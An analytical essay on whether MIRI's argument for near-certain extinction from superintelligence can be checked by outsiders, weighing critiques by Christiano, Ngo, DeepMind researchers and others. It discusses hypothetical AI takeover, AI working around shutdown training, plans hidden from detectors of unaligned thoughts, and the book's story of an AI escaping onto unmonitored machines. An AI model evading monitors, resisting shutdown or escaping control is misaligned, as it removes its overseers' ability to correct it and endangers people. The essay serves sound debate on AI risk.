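# Is MIRI's case for near-certain AI doom clear and checkable by outsiders?

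## What does MIRI claim, and what would it take to check it?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit organisation in Berkeley, California. Its leaders hold that if anyone builds artificial intelligence far smarter than people, using anything like today's methods, it will almost certainly kill everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to MIRI, they first wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would lead to greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment, the problem of getting an AI to have and keep the goals its makers intend. Nate Soares, a former Google engineer who joined in 2014, is now its president. Rob Bensinger, a staff member, wrote some of the shorter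 statements of its case.

MIRI asks governments to halt frontier AI research on the basis of this case, so outsiders have a practical reason to want to assess it. People disagree about whether outsiders can. In June 2022, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote in a reply to Yudkowsky that Yudkowsky's confidence went far beyond his published arguments. MIRI's defenders answer that the reasoning has been published and that critics have not engaged with it.

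### A conditional claim

MIRI words its claim most carefully in *The Problem*, a 2025 introduction for general readers. It defines superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in every capacity, including scientific and military ones. If researchers build it with anything like the field's current understanding or methods, MIRI writes, "the expected outcome is human extinction". In the sentence that Lawfare quotes from their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write, without a "probably", that if anyone builds superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques", "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die".

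In *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 post on artificial general intelligence (AGI), Yudkowsky claims that people cannot make a powerful AI safe, even by a low standard, in the time available with the techniques they have. He would accept a powerful AI with less than a fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks safe superintelligence is possible in principle, and guesses that people could build an aligned one in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future.

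None of this is a forecast, because people might never build superintelligence, or might learn to build it differently. Soares did make a forecast in October 2026, when the podcast host Nicholas Thompson asked him whether there was more than a 50% chance that humans would be gone in ten years. Soares answered, "More than 50% that we don't have a decade" (Gioino, 2026, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*). That probability is roughly the chance that someone builds superintelligence within the decade multiplied by the chance that everyone dies if they do. If the second chance were 95%, for example, the first would need to be only about 53% to give even odds. A reader who thinks the technology is fifty years away can reject Soares's forecast and still accept the conditional claim. If nobody has built a superintelligence by 2036, that won't count for or against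 the conditional claim.

In *The Problem*, MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" if governments make no aggressive policy response soon. This estimate doesn't assume any particular method of building superintelligence, so it also reflects the leaders' belief that, without a halt, somebody will build it before anyone knows how to align it. In the same document, MIRI cites other worried researchers whose estimates are alarming but fall short of near-certainty. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, said in 2024 that he thought the existential threat was above 50%. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team on aligning superintelligence, had said somewhere between 10% and 90%.

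### The argument in six steps

1. AI will not stop at human level. Go programs went within a year from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, developers can enlarge an AI by connecting more chips, and an AI that can do AI research can speed up its own improvement.

2. A superintelligence will behave as though it has goals. Finishing a long and difficult project means working round one obstacle after another towards a fixed end, and MIRI regards this as essentially the same thing as pursuing a goal. The chess program Stockfish does it without any feelings or desires. For a system of this sort, people who try to shut it down or change its goal are obstacles too.

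3. Training does not settle which goals it has. Engineers do not write a modern AI's goals into it. They run a procedure that adjusts the system until its outputs score well, and quite different internal goals could produce the same good scores. MIRI's main analogy is natural selection, which favoured only the passing on of genes. It produced humans who like sweet and fatty food, a taste that once went with good nutrition and now leads them to junk food.

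4. Almost any wrong goal is lethal at that level of ability. Resources and control help with nearly every goal, while humans use up resources and could build a rival AI. As a lower bound on the AI's strength, MIRI imagines a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than people, which comes to about two hundred years of thinking a week. MIRI grants that the need for experiments would slow them down, though not by enough to save anyone.

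5. There is only one critical try. Engineers usually learn from failure, and they can learn a good deal from weak AI systems. But the first time anyone runs a system able to defeat humanity, a failure of alignment leaves nobody to correct it. Whatever worked on weak systems has to carry over to a strong one, which has options that no weak system ever had.

6. Nobody has an adequate plan. MIRI's example is OpenAI, which set up a team for aligning superintelligence in July 2023 while admitting that its existing techniques would not scale that far. It disbanded the team ten months later.

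MIRI concludes that the world should stop advancing AI until researchers agree that they can proceed safely. Yudkowsky puts most weight on the claim that people get only one critical try at making a dangerously powerful AI safe. He writes that "practically all of the real lethality comes" from this. He thinks that with unlimited retries, people would find out within a hundred years which ideas work. The claim also makes MIRI's case harder to test, because it implies that good behaviour in weaker systems is poor evidence of how the dangerously powerful one will behave.

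### From *AGI Ruin* to the book

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) sets the argument out differently, in 43 numbered items divided into three sections. In Section A (items 1 to 9) he argues that failure is fatal and that someone would have to use a powerful AI for a "pivotal act", a single action that stops anyone else from building a lethal one. He gives the example of burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI, to show how much power is required, and says he does not advocate it. Section B covers the technical obstacles. Items 10 to 15 concern distribution shift, the difference between the safe situations in which developers train an AI and the dangerous ones it later meets. Items 16 to 24 deal with getting chosen goals into a system, 25 to 33 with finding out what it is thinking, and 34 to 36 with schemes he considers unworkable. Section C (37 to 43) covers the AI safety field's failings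 and, in places, Yudkowsky's own position in it.

Item 27 is a short, representative example. Yudkowsky writes: "When you explicitly optimize against a detector of unaligned thoughts ..." Suppose engineers have a tool that reads a model's internal activity and flags hostile plans, and they train the model until the flags stop. The training rewards any change that stops the flags, whether the plans disappear or merely take a form that the tool misses. The mechanism is clear enough, but Yudkowsky doesn't estimate how often training would produce hidden plans instead of harmless ones.

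Other items are long paragraphs with digressions, and some are judgements of people's competence. Yudkowsky marks a few as especially important but does not say which ones the conclusion does not depend on. He apologises at the start for offering "a poorly organized list of individual rants" after several failed attempts to write something well organised. He also assumes that readers already accept orthogonality (an AI of any intelligence can have almost any goal) and instrumental convergence (nearly all goals call for resources, power and survival), and he refers everyone else to a different introduction. In a later version on its website, MIRI explains both ideas in plain terms, drops the apology, keeps the 36 items of Sections A and B nearly intact and replaces Section C with a shorter unnumbered passage.

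Bensinger tried a simpler approach in April 2023 with *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, a list of ten points whose core, he says, fits into a tweet. His most useful addition is a thought experiment that doesn't rely on treating an AI as an agent or on what it wants. He imagines picking a plan at random, weighted by length, from all the plans that would achieve some superhumanly hard task, such as running a human brain as fast software. He argues that carrying out this plan would very probably kill everyone, because most plans that succeed at something so hard gather resources and remove threats along the way. He then makes a separate claim, specific enough for a critic to reject, that current machine learning is on track to produce things more like random plans than like the plans of a civilisation of brilliant humans. He concedes in a footnote that neither is a particularly good approximation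 of real systems.

Bensinger also argues that many separate paths lead to disaster and few lead away from it. He does not treat this as decisive, since NASA's rockets usually fly even though many things have to go right at once. He is "not totally confident" of the outcome, and he does not expect readers to reach his level of confidence from a quick overview. In another footnote he reprints an exchange in which Aryeh Englander tells Yudkowsky that he follows the main arguments but not the certainty. Englander says that other informed people have different models of the problem, and that some chance that they are right should lower the estimated probability of doom. Yudkowsky answers that nobody can extract good outcomes from uncertainty. Someone who is unsure how rockets work, he says, should not expect a rocket to land on target. Englander objects that the rocket comparison is itself in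 dispute.

The philosopher David Chalmers asked for something stricter, a canonical source with explicit premises and a conclusion. Bensinger's reply of May 2023, *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, has five premises. The first three hold by default, unless breakthroughs intervene:

1. An AI that can reason about the hard sciences as well as people do, that understands its situation and that places no value on human survival will seek to kill all humans if it can.
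2. Such an AI will in fact place no value on human survival.
3. Developers will scale early systems of this kind to the point where they are able to kill everyone.
4. If breakthroughs in alignment or global coordination are very unlikely to arrive first, the premises above make it very likely that early systems will kill everyone.
5. Such breakthroughs are very unlikely to arrive first.

A reader can say which premise of this argument they reject. Bensinger counts such an AI as invented once a developer correctly recognises that it could build one within a year, and he thinks humanity will very probably destroy itself within five years of that point. But he calls the argument's structure artificial. He writes that people's actual reasons are "a probabilistic update based on many lines of evidence", which varies from person to person and can be hard to draw out. He knows of no good source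 that fully captures MIRI's reasons for expecting goal-directed behaviour. He quotes Soares on the difficulty of alignment, but Soares's main reason is his experience of working on the problem, which outsiders cannot inspect.

In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. Malo Bourgon, its new chief executive, explained that the institute had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and that its 2017 research push had, in Soares's words, "largely failed". Meanwhile the public and policymakers had taken the warnings more seriously than MIRI expected. At a US Senate forum that Bourgon attended in 2023, Chuck Schumer opened by asking the participants for their probability of doom. By December MIRI (2024) was calling the case for its new strategy "a lot simpler and less technical" than the case for its old one. One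 colleague, Lisa Thiergart, dissented in a footnote to the January announcement. She thought the more critical gap was in technical arguments, ideally with empirical grounding, for government scientists and decision-makers in AI companies.

*The Problem* came out of the new strategy. MIRI posted it on its website in February 2025 and in August on LessWrong, a forum central to this debate. Its headings are claims, so readers can see the outline of the argument by skimming them, and MIRI explains the premises that Yudkowsky had taken for granted. It also responds to objections. Some economists' reasoning suggests that a superintelligence would gain by trading with humans, as a strong country gains by trading with a weak one. MIRI answers that people did not keep trading with horses once they had cars. *The Problem* also proposes a different remedy, something close to a worldwide halt in hardware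 and software progress. In 2022 Yudkowsky had written that people could not simply decide against building AGI, because restraint would only buy time without a complete halt.

The book followed in September 2025 and became a *New York Times* bestseller, according to 80,000 Hours' *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* (2026). In *Resources for Introduction*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they wrote it to stand on its own and cover "the entire core argument", with online supplements for each chapter that address further questions and objections. Outsiders who want to know what MIRI thinks therefore have one place to start, which Chalmers did not have in 2023. The book also contains a story in which an AI escapes from its laboratory, copies itself onto unmonitored machines and eventually releases a virus. The story is an illustration of the danger, not a prediction. Soares has said that a real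 escaped AI would probably act faster. He compares his confidence to that of someone playing chess against the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen, in that he is sure of the result but less sure which piece will deliver mate.

### Legible and checkable

An argument is legible if an outsider can identify each premise and inference in the written version and say which one they reject. It is checkable if an observation, prediction or proof that both sides accept could confirm or undermine it.

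An argument can be clear or checkable without being both. Suppose a mechanic listens to a car and says the gearbox will fail within a month, but can't explain what in the sound led her to think so. The owner has no reasoning to dispute, but he can wait a month to see whether she was right. Now suppose she explains in writing, step by step, why the engine will burst if anyone drives the car at 150 miles an hour. The owner can dispute any step, but the only direct test would wreck the car if she is right. He may still be able to check parts of her reasoning by examining the metal for cracks or running an engine of the same make on a test bench.

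The direct test of MIRI's case is the event MIRI wants to prevent, so outsiders have to judge the case in other ways. They can read the argument closely and ask whether the reasons given for its steps support a figure "upward of 90%" or only a serious risk. They can check whether anything observable before the critical try counts for or against those steps. They can also look at whether informed people outside MIRI are convinced after examining the case and, if not, which step they reject.

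## Does the published argument support near-certainty?

Christiano opens his 2022 reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, with 19 agreements. He thinks powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly taking power from humanity, perhaps in an abrupt coup. He expects AI to become wildly superhuman and sees no strong technical obstacle around the human level. He agrees that training an AI to score well on some measure doesn't generally make a high score its goal, and that no current plan for alignment is likely to work without a lot of revision.

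Christiano accepts some version of nearly all six steps in MIRI's argument. He mainly doubts the second, on goal-directed behaviour, where he finds Yudkowsky's reasoning too loose. Yet in the discussion under his post, he put the risk of losing control to misaligned AI nearer to 20% than to 99.99%, and the risk of extinction a little lower. So a reader can accept most of the steps in a moderate form and still estimate a much lower risk than MIRI's "upward of 90%".

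Christiano follows the agreements with 27 disagreements, which he describes as "mostly stated without argument". He rarely restates the claim he is disputing, so an outsider has to read Yudkowsky's list alongside his. A list like this can show where Yudkowsky's argument has gaps, but not that he is wrong.

### Learning before the critical try

Christiano's first complaint is that Yudkowsky switches between claiming that people must get alignment right on the first critical try and claiming that they can learn nothing about alignment from experiments and failures before then. Christiano accepts the first claim but rejects the second. Someone who jumps with a home-made parachute also gets one critical try, but can test the parachute first by dropping it from the plane with sandbags attached.

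The preparations he has in mind are small-scale models of alignment failures, theoretical questions that researchers can work on now, and standards for interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) that nobody can yet meet. He also thinks researchers can study deception in advance, including cases where an AI behaves well only because people are watching. He worries that companies can build valuable products without doing any of this work, which in his view makes the institutional problem vastly harder and the scientific problem only somewhat harder.

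Yudkowsky has since described his position in a way that meets the objection. He accepts that we can learn something from attempts on weaker systems, where failure is safe, but thinks that guessing the solution would still be impossibly hard and that humanity should back off and enhance human intelligence before going on. This clears up the ambiguity but leaves open how much of what works on weak systems carries over to strong ones. Yudkowsky's answer is "far too little", and calling the problem impossibly hard restates that answer without supporting it.

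One commenter on Christiano's post suggested a position in between, that even perfect use of experiments would prevent only the embarrassing failures, and that failures nobody could have prepared for would turn up later. The commenter said the outcome would depend on how many of these surprises occur and how long people must live with dangerous systems before automated researchers solve alignment. Someone who holds this view could think doom almost certain or fairly unlikely.

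### Objections to particular plans

Yudkowsky often argues that a proposal for aligning AI will fail because one way of carrying it out is flawed. Christiano replies that future researchers can choose how to carry it out. Anyone who says a line of research is hopeless has to show that no version of it would work, and should at least start with the strongest existing versions.

For example, item 27 of *AGI Ruin* warns about training a model against a detector of hostile plans. Engineers could instead keep the detector out of training and use it to decide whether to run the model. Yudkowsky answers in item 26 that engineers who catch a medium-strength system planning to kill people don't learn from that how to build a stronger system without such plans.

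Eight members of the alignment team at DeepMind, Google's AI company, commented on both items in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022). On item 26, one mostly agreed but thought Yudkowsky understated how much such a discovery would change the debate among governments and AI companies. On item 27, another mostly agreed but called the wording misleading because it implies that the training would definitely produce a deceptive model, when it might produce an aligned one.

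Critics complain that MIRI ignores the strongest plans. Its best answer is a 2022 post in which Soares goes through about a dozen of them, mostly as imagined conversations with their proponents. One is eliciting latent knowledge, a proposal from Christiano's research group. Developers would train a second system to report what the first one knows, including whether it is considering deception. Soares objects that the AI might gain new abilities from something other than training, much as human technology accumulated through culture rather than genes, and that further training might then not correct it quickly enough. He adds that the AI's concepts might change so fast that the second system could no longer read them.

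These are real reasons, and they apply to more than one version of the plan, because any method that relies on training to correct an AI has to deal with abilities that arrive some other way. But Soares says he is "not attempting to provide full arguments" and has probably misunderstood some of the proposals. His most common objection is that a plan assumes away the hard part, by which he always means a sudden generalisation of the AI's abilities. Owen Cotton-Barratt, whose work on truthful AI was on Soares's list, replied that he and his co-authors had never meant it to solve that problem.

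Soares also calls the problem "normally hard" and attributes his pessimism to how few people are working on it. This is difficult to reconcile with Yudkowsky calling it "impossibly hard", though Yudkowsky is talking about getting it right without retries. If Soares is right, part of MIRI's confidence rests on a judgement about researchers' priorities, which can change.

### The sharp left turn

Christiano thinks many of Yudkowsky's points about how AI will behave outside its training are roughly right, but "way too sloppy to reach reasonable conclusions after several steps of inference". In particular, he foresees no way of building AI that requires a big leap from low to high intelligence. He thinks developers would keep training a system as it gradually became more capable, and could correct problems as they appeared.

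The sharp left turn is MIRI's reason for expecting a leap. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares predicts that an AI's abilities will start to generalise far beyond its training, to fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, but that its alignment will not. He argues that many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, so capable systems tend to acquire the same general skills. He sees no comparable pull towards the goals their developers intended, because good reasoning works equally well for almost any goal. Developers may have trained the AI to accept being switched off, but he expects that a better reasoner will tend to find its way around that training, because being switched off gets in the way of nearly every goal.

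Soares imagines a company called OpenMind that trains its AI to let operators remove it from video games and to answer moral questions well. The staff conclude that alignment was easy. Then the system takes the "sharp left turn" and stops behaving as they trained it to.

The mechanism is fairly clear, but the argument that it will happen is much thinner. Soares says he is "flatly summarizing my point instead of arguing for it". He lists some objections he has heard but doesn't answer them, remarking instead that not believing in the hard problem is a sure way to avoid tackling it.

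Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind wrote a refinement of the idea. According to Longterm Wiki, it separates how abilities generalise from how goals generalise, and examines which alignment properties would be fragile. The explainer *What is the "sharp left turn"?* also breaks the scenario into separate claims, including that an AI's abilities will generalise to many domains, possibly all at once, and that alignment techniques that worked before will fail during the transition. For this to end in disaster, people must also fail to intervene while it is happening.

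Splitting up the scenario makes it much easier for readers to say exactly which part they doubt. A reader might expect AI to become good at almost everything but doubt that this will happen suddenly. As a commenter on Soares's post pointed out, if the gains are gradual, developers can keep correcting an AI's alignment as its abilities grow. The scenario is still vague about how sudden the transition has to be and how much alignment would survive it.

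Another commenter asked why an AI would learn to pursue goals relentlessly before or around the time it becomes superhuman at science. Soares treats the two as closely linked. The commenter compared this to someone before the industrial revolution reasoning that, because matter and energy are fundamentally the same, people who could soon produce huge amounts of energy would soon produce huge amounts of matter too. The premise is true, but a huge amount of energy makes very little matter. If the link between relentlessness and scientific ability is similarly lopsided, AI could do excellent science for a long time without resisting its operators.

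Soares's main evidence for the sharp left turn is MIRI's usual analogy with natural selection. He stresses that humans didn't make passing on their genes a goal even once they were clever enough to understand it, and that they invented condoms.

Critics have attacked the analogy from several directions:

- Humans may have pulled ahead of other animals because they invented culture, which let each generation build on the last. An AI trained on human writing already has that culture, so it might not get a second leap of the same kind. Soares mentions this objection but doesn't answer it.
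- Evolution didn't set human values directly. It built a system of rewards in the brain, and each person's values form through learning under those rewards. One commenter argued that the right comparison is therefore between people's values and what their brains reward.
- By evolution's own standard humans have done extremely well, since they have left far more descendants than other apes.
- Christiano prefers the analogy of animal breeding, because developers can shape training deliberately. He thinks humans bred for friendliness would quite likely be friendly across the present range of human ability. If the friendliest and smartest of them ran the programme carefully, he thinks it might fail only far beyond that range.

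Soares grants that developers, unlike natural selection, can foresee problems, and says that a convincing case would have to explain why current proposals fail anyway. A commenter quoted a different reply from Ronny Fernandez, who says the analogy is only an illustration and was never what convinced people. Fernandez's own reason is that general intelligence has a short description and human values have a long one, so a search for capable systems will find intelligence easily and the right values hardly ever. This may be a better argument, but it needs separate evidence that training works like such a search.

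A later reviewer of Soares's post called it among the most important of 2022 and complained that many people in the field had missed the mechanism. According to the reviewer, training favours a more coherent agent because it performs better, but nothing in training ensures that this agent keeps the goals of the less coherent system it replaces. The review supports MIRI's complaint that critics haven't understood the argument. It also suggests that the original post is hard to follow, and the reviewer admitted to not understanding the problem well either.

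In January 2025 Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, tried to reconcile the two sides in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*. He replaces the evolution analogy with his own and finds reasons in it for both reassurance and concern. He also presents the opposite case, that alignment generalises further than capabilities. He thinks the two sides disagree partly because they make different assumptions about how much AI systems will work autonomously rather than under supervision. He ends up mostly pessimistic, but his version gives outsiders a definite question to ask about any proposed system, which is how much it will learn without anyone checking.

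### Confidence and explanation

Overall, Christiano thinks Yudkowsky raises many good considerations, backed by pretty clear arguments, but then makes confident assertions "much stronger than anything suggested by actual argument". He says most of the arguments behind this confidence have not appeared publicly in a form people can examine.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had debated Yudkowsky, agreed in a comment under Christiano's post. Yudkowsky had often told him how hard he found it to explain his ideas. Ngo thought that someone who understood those ideas well enough to justify such confidence would find them easier to explain, and would have much more to say about the details of goal-directed behaviour and human evolution. He sympathised with Yudkowsky for having argued with many people who were bad at understanding him, but thought the lack of detail was now the bigger obstacle.

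Another reader objected that experts can be right before they can explain why, and that their confidence should depend on whether they are right, not on how easily they can persuade others. Ngo accepted that this can happen, but said that such intuitions still need to lead to successful predictions. The objection is a fair defence of Yudkowsky's private confidence, but it doesn't support the written argument, because it implies that his confidence rests on something outside that argument.

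An exchange in the same comments shows that the case lacks an argument about when an AI trained to imitate people would start pursuing its own ends. Christiano had said that AI trained to imitate human thought might be competitive by the time AI transforms the world. Yudkowsky answered that imitation can produce powerful systems, but that in the limit it produces a powerful optimiser that pursues its own ends and has worked out how to imitate people. Christiano replied that what matters is whether this happens before or after the system becomes superhuman, and that Yudkowsky had given little argument about the timing. Another commenter then offered an argument about timing, but couldn't turn it into a concrete milestone.

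Bensinger has answered critics more directly on some points. When a reader complained that Soares simply assumes a rogue AI would defeat humanity, Bensinger gave reasons that others can dispute. He argued that evolution never selected humans for science and that the average person can't multiply two eight-digit numbers in their head in a second, so he expects deliberately optimised systems to go far beyond human reasoning. He also thinks there is already more than enough computing power to run them. On another occasion, a critic said that people at MIRI brush counterarguments aside with replies of varying quality, and Bensinger asked for an example of a reply that was wrong. The critic reread one of Soares's posts and said it often stated what Soares believes but gave few mechanisms or counterarguments.

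The eight specialists in the DeepMind survey accepted much of the argument without accepting its conclusion. They agreed most with the claims that human-level ability is nothing special, that an unaligned superintelligence could easily take over, and that training an AI towards a goal doesn't instil that goal. They disagreed most with the claims that someone must perform a pivotal act and that a world which is going to survive would already have a plan. They were divided over whether people can cooperate to avoid building AGI, whether capabilities generalise further than alignment, and whether an AI's concepts will be alien to humans.

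Eight people from one team are a small sample, and some of them rated short summaries instead of Yudkowsky's own text. More seriously, the team points out that respondents often agreed with a statement but disagreed about how much it adds to the risk, and the survey recorded only one rating for both. Someone who agrees that there is one critical try may still think, like Christiano, that people can learn a great deal before it. The survey is therefore good evidence that many of Yudkowsky's premises are reasonable, but very weak evidence that the chance of doom is above 90%.

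### Five steps to doom, or five to survival

How confident anyone should be also depends on how the steps combine. The numbers below are invented to illustrate this.

| Structure of the argument | Assumed chances | Chance of doom |
|---|---|---|
| Doom needs all of five steps | 99% for each step, given the ones before | 95% |
| Doom needs all of five steps | 90% for each step, given the ones before | 59% |
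| Survival needs all of five successes | 50% each, independent | 97% |
| Survival needs all of five successes | 50% each, but all depend on whether humanity is competent | 70% |
| Any one of five safety approaches is enough | 20% each, independent | 33% |

If doom requires five things to happen, 95% confidence in doom requires about 99% confidence in each. If survival instead requires five successes, each with a 50% chance, the chance of survival is about 3%, so modest pessimism is enough to make doom nearly certain. But the 3% figure assumes the successes are independent. The fourth row assumes a 50% chance that humanity turns out to be competent. Each success has a 90% chance if it does and a 10% chance if it doesn't. Each still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance of survival rises to about 30%.

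Soares claims that survival requires many successes, and in 2022 he listed some of them: a workable strategy for using AI safely, enough time, a technical solution, and organisations able to tell real solutions from fake ones. Bensinger argues similarly for one part of the case. In his ten-point list for MIRI, he says that AI has several advantages over humans, such as speed and mathematical ability, and that any one of them would be enough for it to outperform humans quickly. Having several such advantages makes that step towards doom more likely, but doom still requires the other steps.

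Christiano thinks there could also be many independent ways for alignment to succeed. He thinks this argument is stronger for alignment than for doom, because people trying to solve alignment already exist, while AI systems trying to cause trouble will exist only if those people have failed at significant parts of the problem. He expects much of the chance of survival to come from worlds where alignment turns out to be fairly easy.

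Both descriptions can be partly right, since one can describe the same future as a chain of steps to disaster or as a list of things that must go well. To get from either description to "upward of 90%", a reader needs to know how likely each item is and how much the items depend on one another. Soares puts the chance of ruin above 90%, but he gives no probabilities for the items on his list, which he calls a toy model. He also grants that a good enough success in one place could make up for a failure in another. The published argument gives an outsider good reason to take the risk seriously, but not enough information to work out why the probability should be above 90% rather than, say, 50%.

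Soares says his view would be overturned if humanity rapidly became much more competent about AGI than it seems to be about everything else. He thinks this is unlikely, citing the US government's response to COVID. The pandemic also made Christiano less confident that humanity would rise to a new challenge with very large stakes. In 2019 he had given it an even chance.

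## Can observations count for or against the case?

In late 2021 MIRI published a series of long conversations in which other alignment researchers questioned Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky repeatedly described things as predictions of his theory of consequentialism (reasoning that picks actions by forecasting their results), and Ngo, one of the researchers, couldn't tell whether the theory was precise enough to predict anything. He would have preferred a full explanation, but that was proving difficult, so he asked for impressive predictions made in advance, which would help him tell clear concepts from "evocative metaphors".

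Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong standard. In an exchange reproduced at the start of the last conversation, which is between him and the alignment researcher Rohin Shah, he pointed out that Newton's theory of gravity predicted the planet Neptune, while probability theory has made no such discovery and people still rightly rely on it. He wanted people to ask how we know that real systems will end up close to the abstraction. That question is fair, but it is empirical, so an outsider still needs to be told what an AI that fits the abstraction would do, before it is dangerous, that other AIs would not.

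Shah wanted to know whether the argument Yudkowsky had given Ngo was his main one, so that refuting it would change Yudkowsky's mind, or one of several, so that refuting it would make almost no difference. Yudkowsky had asked people not to call anything his "main argument" unless he had done so himself, and said he had tailored these answers to Ngo's questions. A critic who doesn't know which kind of argument it is can't tell how much refuting it would weaken Yudkowsky's case.

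Yudkowsky kept saying that reality surprises people like Christiano. Christiano thought this was nonsense and offered to bet on whatever Yudkowsky wanted. Yudkowsky's position was that the outcome is easier to predict than the steps leading to it. Someone who knows physics might predict that humans will one day send a probe to the Moon, but not know when, or what rockets will be able to do in five years. Forecasts like this can be sound, but people trust the one about the Moon because physics had already passed many other tests.

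Yudkowsky and Christiano did disagree about the course AI development would take. Yudkowsky named some events he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years at some point before the world ends. Christiano was happy to bet on that, but noted that Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was ending, so any payment would arrive just before the end. In another conversation, Yudkowsky counted one recent AI result as "an iota of evidence" for Christiano. He said another result, a program for learning Atari games, would falsify Christiano's view of modern AI if the reports were true. Such results are mainly evidence about how abruptly AI improves. They matter to the case for doom indirectly, because gradual progress would give people more chances to learn before the first critical try.

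### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky managed to agree on one bet, which Christiano (2022) described in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. They bet on whether an AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, in any year from 2022 to 2025. The AI had to exist before the contest and work within the usual time limits. Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky above 16%. Christiano gave a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem, which he defined as problem 6 in most years.

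In July 2025 OpenAI and Google both announced gold-level scores. Willison (2025) reports in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that each system scored 35 out of 42 points, solving the first five problems and missing the sixth. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reports that OpenAI said its model used only general-purpose techniques and worked without tools or the internet. Christiano confirmed that he had lost.

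Christiano had said in advance that if he lost, Yudkowsky would earn one "bit" of credit, a factor of two, for having given the outcome twice the probability Christiano did. Had no AI won gold, Christiano would have earned only an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky had given it 84%. Christiano also expected that losing would raise his own probability of a very abrupt AI takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%, though by less if the winning AI couldn't solve the hardest problems, which turned out to be the case.

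So Yudkowsky's sense of how suddenly AI can improve deserves somewhat more weight than it did in 2021. But the win is small, because Christiano had described the bet as mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in, and one commenter thought that most people in deep learning would have given a probability above 16%. The gold medal also has no bearing on whether a superintelligence would care about people.

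### Yudkowsky's older forecasts

If the written argument doesn't get a reader to 90%, the rest of the confidence has to come from Yudkowsky's judgement, and then his record as a forecaster matters. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, argued that people should not defer to him on AI risk more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about it for a long time. Ben Garfinkel gave several examples:

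- In 1999 Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology "no later than 2010", and thought that it would lead to human extinction by default.
- In 2001 he apparently believed that his small team could build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.
- In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers in a basement finding some deep insights and writing an AI that could then reprogram itself. In practice AI has needed enormous amounts of computing power and data.

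Garfinkel says he cherry-picked these examples and that a fuller survey would look better for Yudkowsky. Defenders replied that Yudkowsky was about twenty when he made the first two forecasts, and that he tells readers on his website to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person. The 2001 forecast also included the words "only a guess". One defender still expects progress to be highly discontinuous and doesn't accept that Yudkowsky lost the debate with Hanson.

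A forecast stays on the record after the forecaster disowns it, though disowning it counts for something if the forecaster has learned from the mistake. Ngo thought Garfinkel had drawn the wrong lesson. In a new field, he wrote, "a mixed track record is the price of entry", and people who never make big claims have no failed forecasts to list. He would give Yudkowsky's general direction more weight than almost anyone else's but discount his exact probabilities, because he thinks Yudkowsky may well be overconfident.

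In later reflections, Garfinkel conceded that he had not properly supported his conclusion about deference. He stood by the nanotechnology example, arguing that plenty of people hold silly opinions at twenty, but very few decide that a new technology will probably kill everyone within about a decade and then found an organisation to prevent it. That seems right, and the example closely resembles Yudkowsky's present view. The old forecasts are evidence about how far to trust Yudkowsky's confidence, but they don't show that any step of the current argument is false. A reader who uses them as Ngo does would still take MIRI's ideas seriously, without adopting its probability of doom.

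*Consider chilling out in 2028* (Valentine, 2025) proposes that people should seriously reconsider their focus on doom if the situation in 2028 feels basically as it did in 2025, with catastrophe still seeming just around the corner. Valentine admits to not knowing how to define "basically" the same. Even a precise version of this test would test predictions of how soon superintelligence will arrive, and a long delay would not refute MIRI's claim about what happens if it is built.

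### Understanding human values and caring about them

The most useful dispute about evidence began in 2023, when the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that language models should have made MIRI more optimistic. He said MIRI had once treated specifying human values as a hard part of the alignment problem. By 2023, GPT-4 could judge ordinary situations about as well as most people, and it usually did what users meant instead of following their words to some absurd conclusion. Barnett thought this showed that one of the difficulties was much smaller than MIRI had expected, though he did not think it solved alignment.

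Yudkowsky answered that getting human values into an AI's predictions is different from getting them into its preferences, and that MIRI had always been talking about preferences. He said MIRI took for granted that a superintelligence would understand what people want and doubted only that it would care.

MIRI's older writings partly support both sides. In a 2007 essay, Yudkowsky imagined a machine that brings about whatever outcome its user specifies. A man whose mother is trapped in a burning building asks for her to be far away from it, and the machine blows up the building, which throws her body clear. Yudkowsky concluded that no wish is safe unless it includes everything the man values. This supports Barnett, because the difficulty is in specifying the values. But the machine has no mind, so the story doesn't show that Yudkowsky expected an intelligent AI to misunderstand people.

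Bensinger explicitly drew MIRI's distinction in 2013, ten years before Barnett's post, when he wrote about a genie that knows what its master wants and doesn't care. In his 2015 paper on value learning, Soares warned that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions would not necessarily act on them. In the same paper, he treated teaching a machine what to value from labelled examples as an open research problem.

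MIRI is therefore right that it did not retroactively invent the distinction between knowing human values and caring about them, but Barnett correctly points out that MIRI also thought putting those values into a usable form would take work. Language models have made some of this work easier, though it is less clear how much. A model may agree with people about ordinary cases and still give a high score to something terrible when a superintelligence searches for the outcome the model rates highest.

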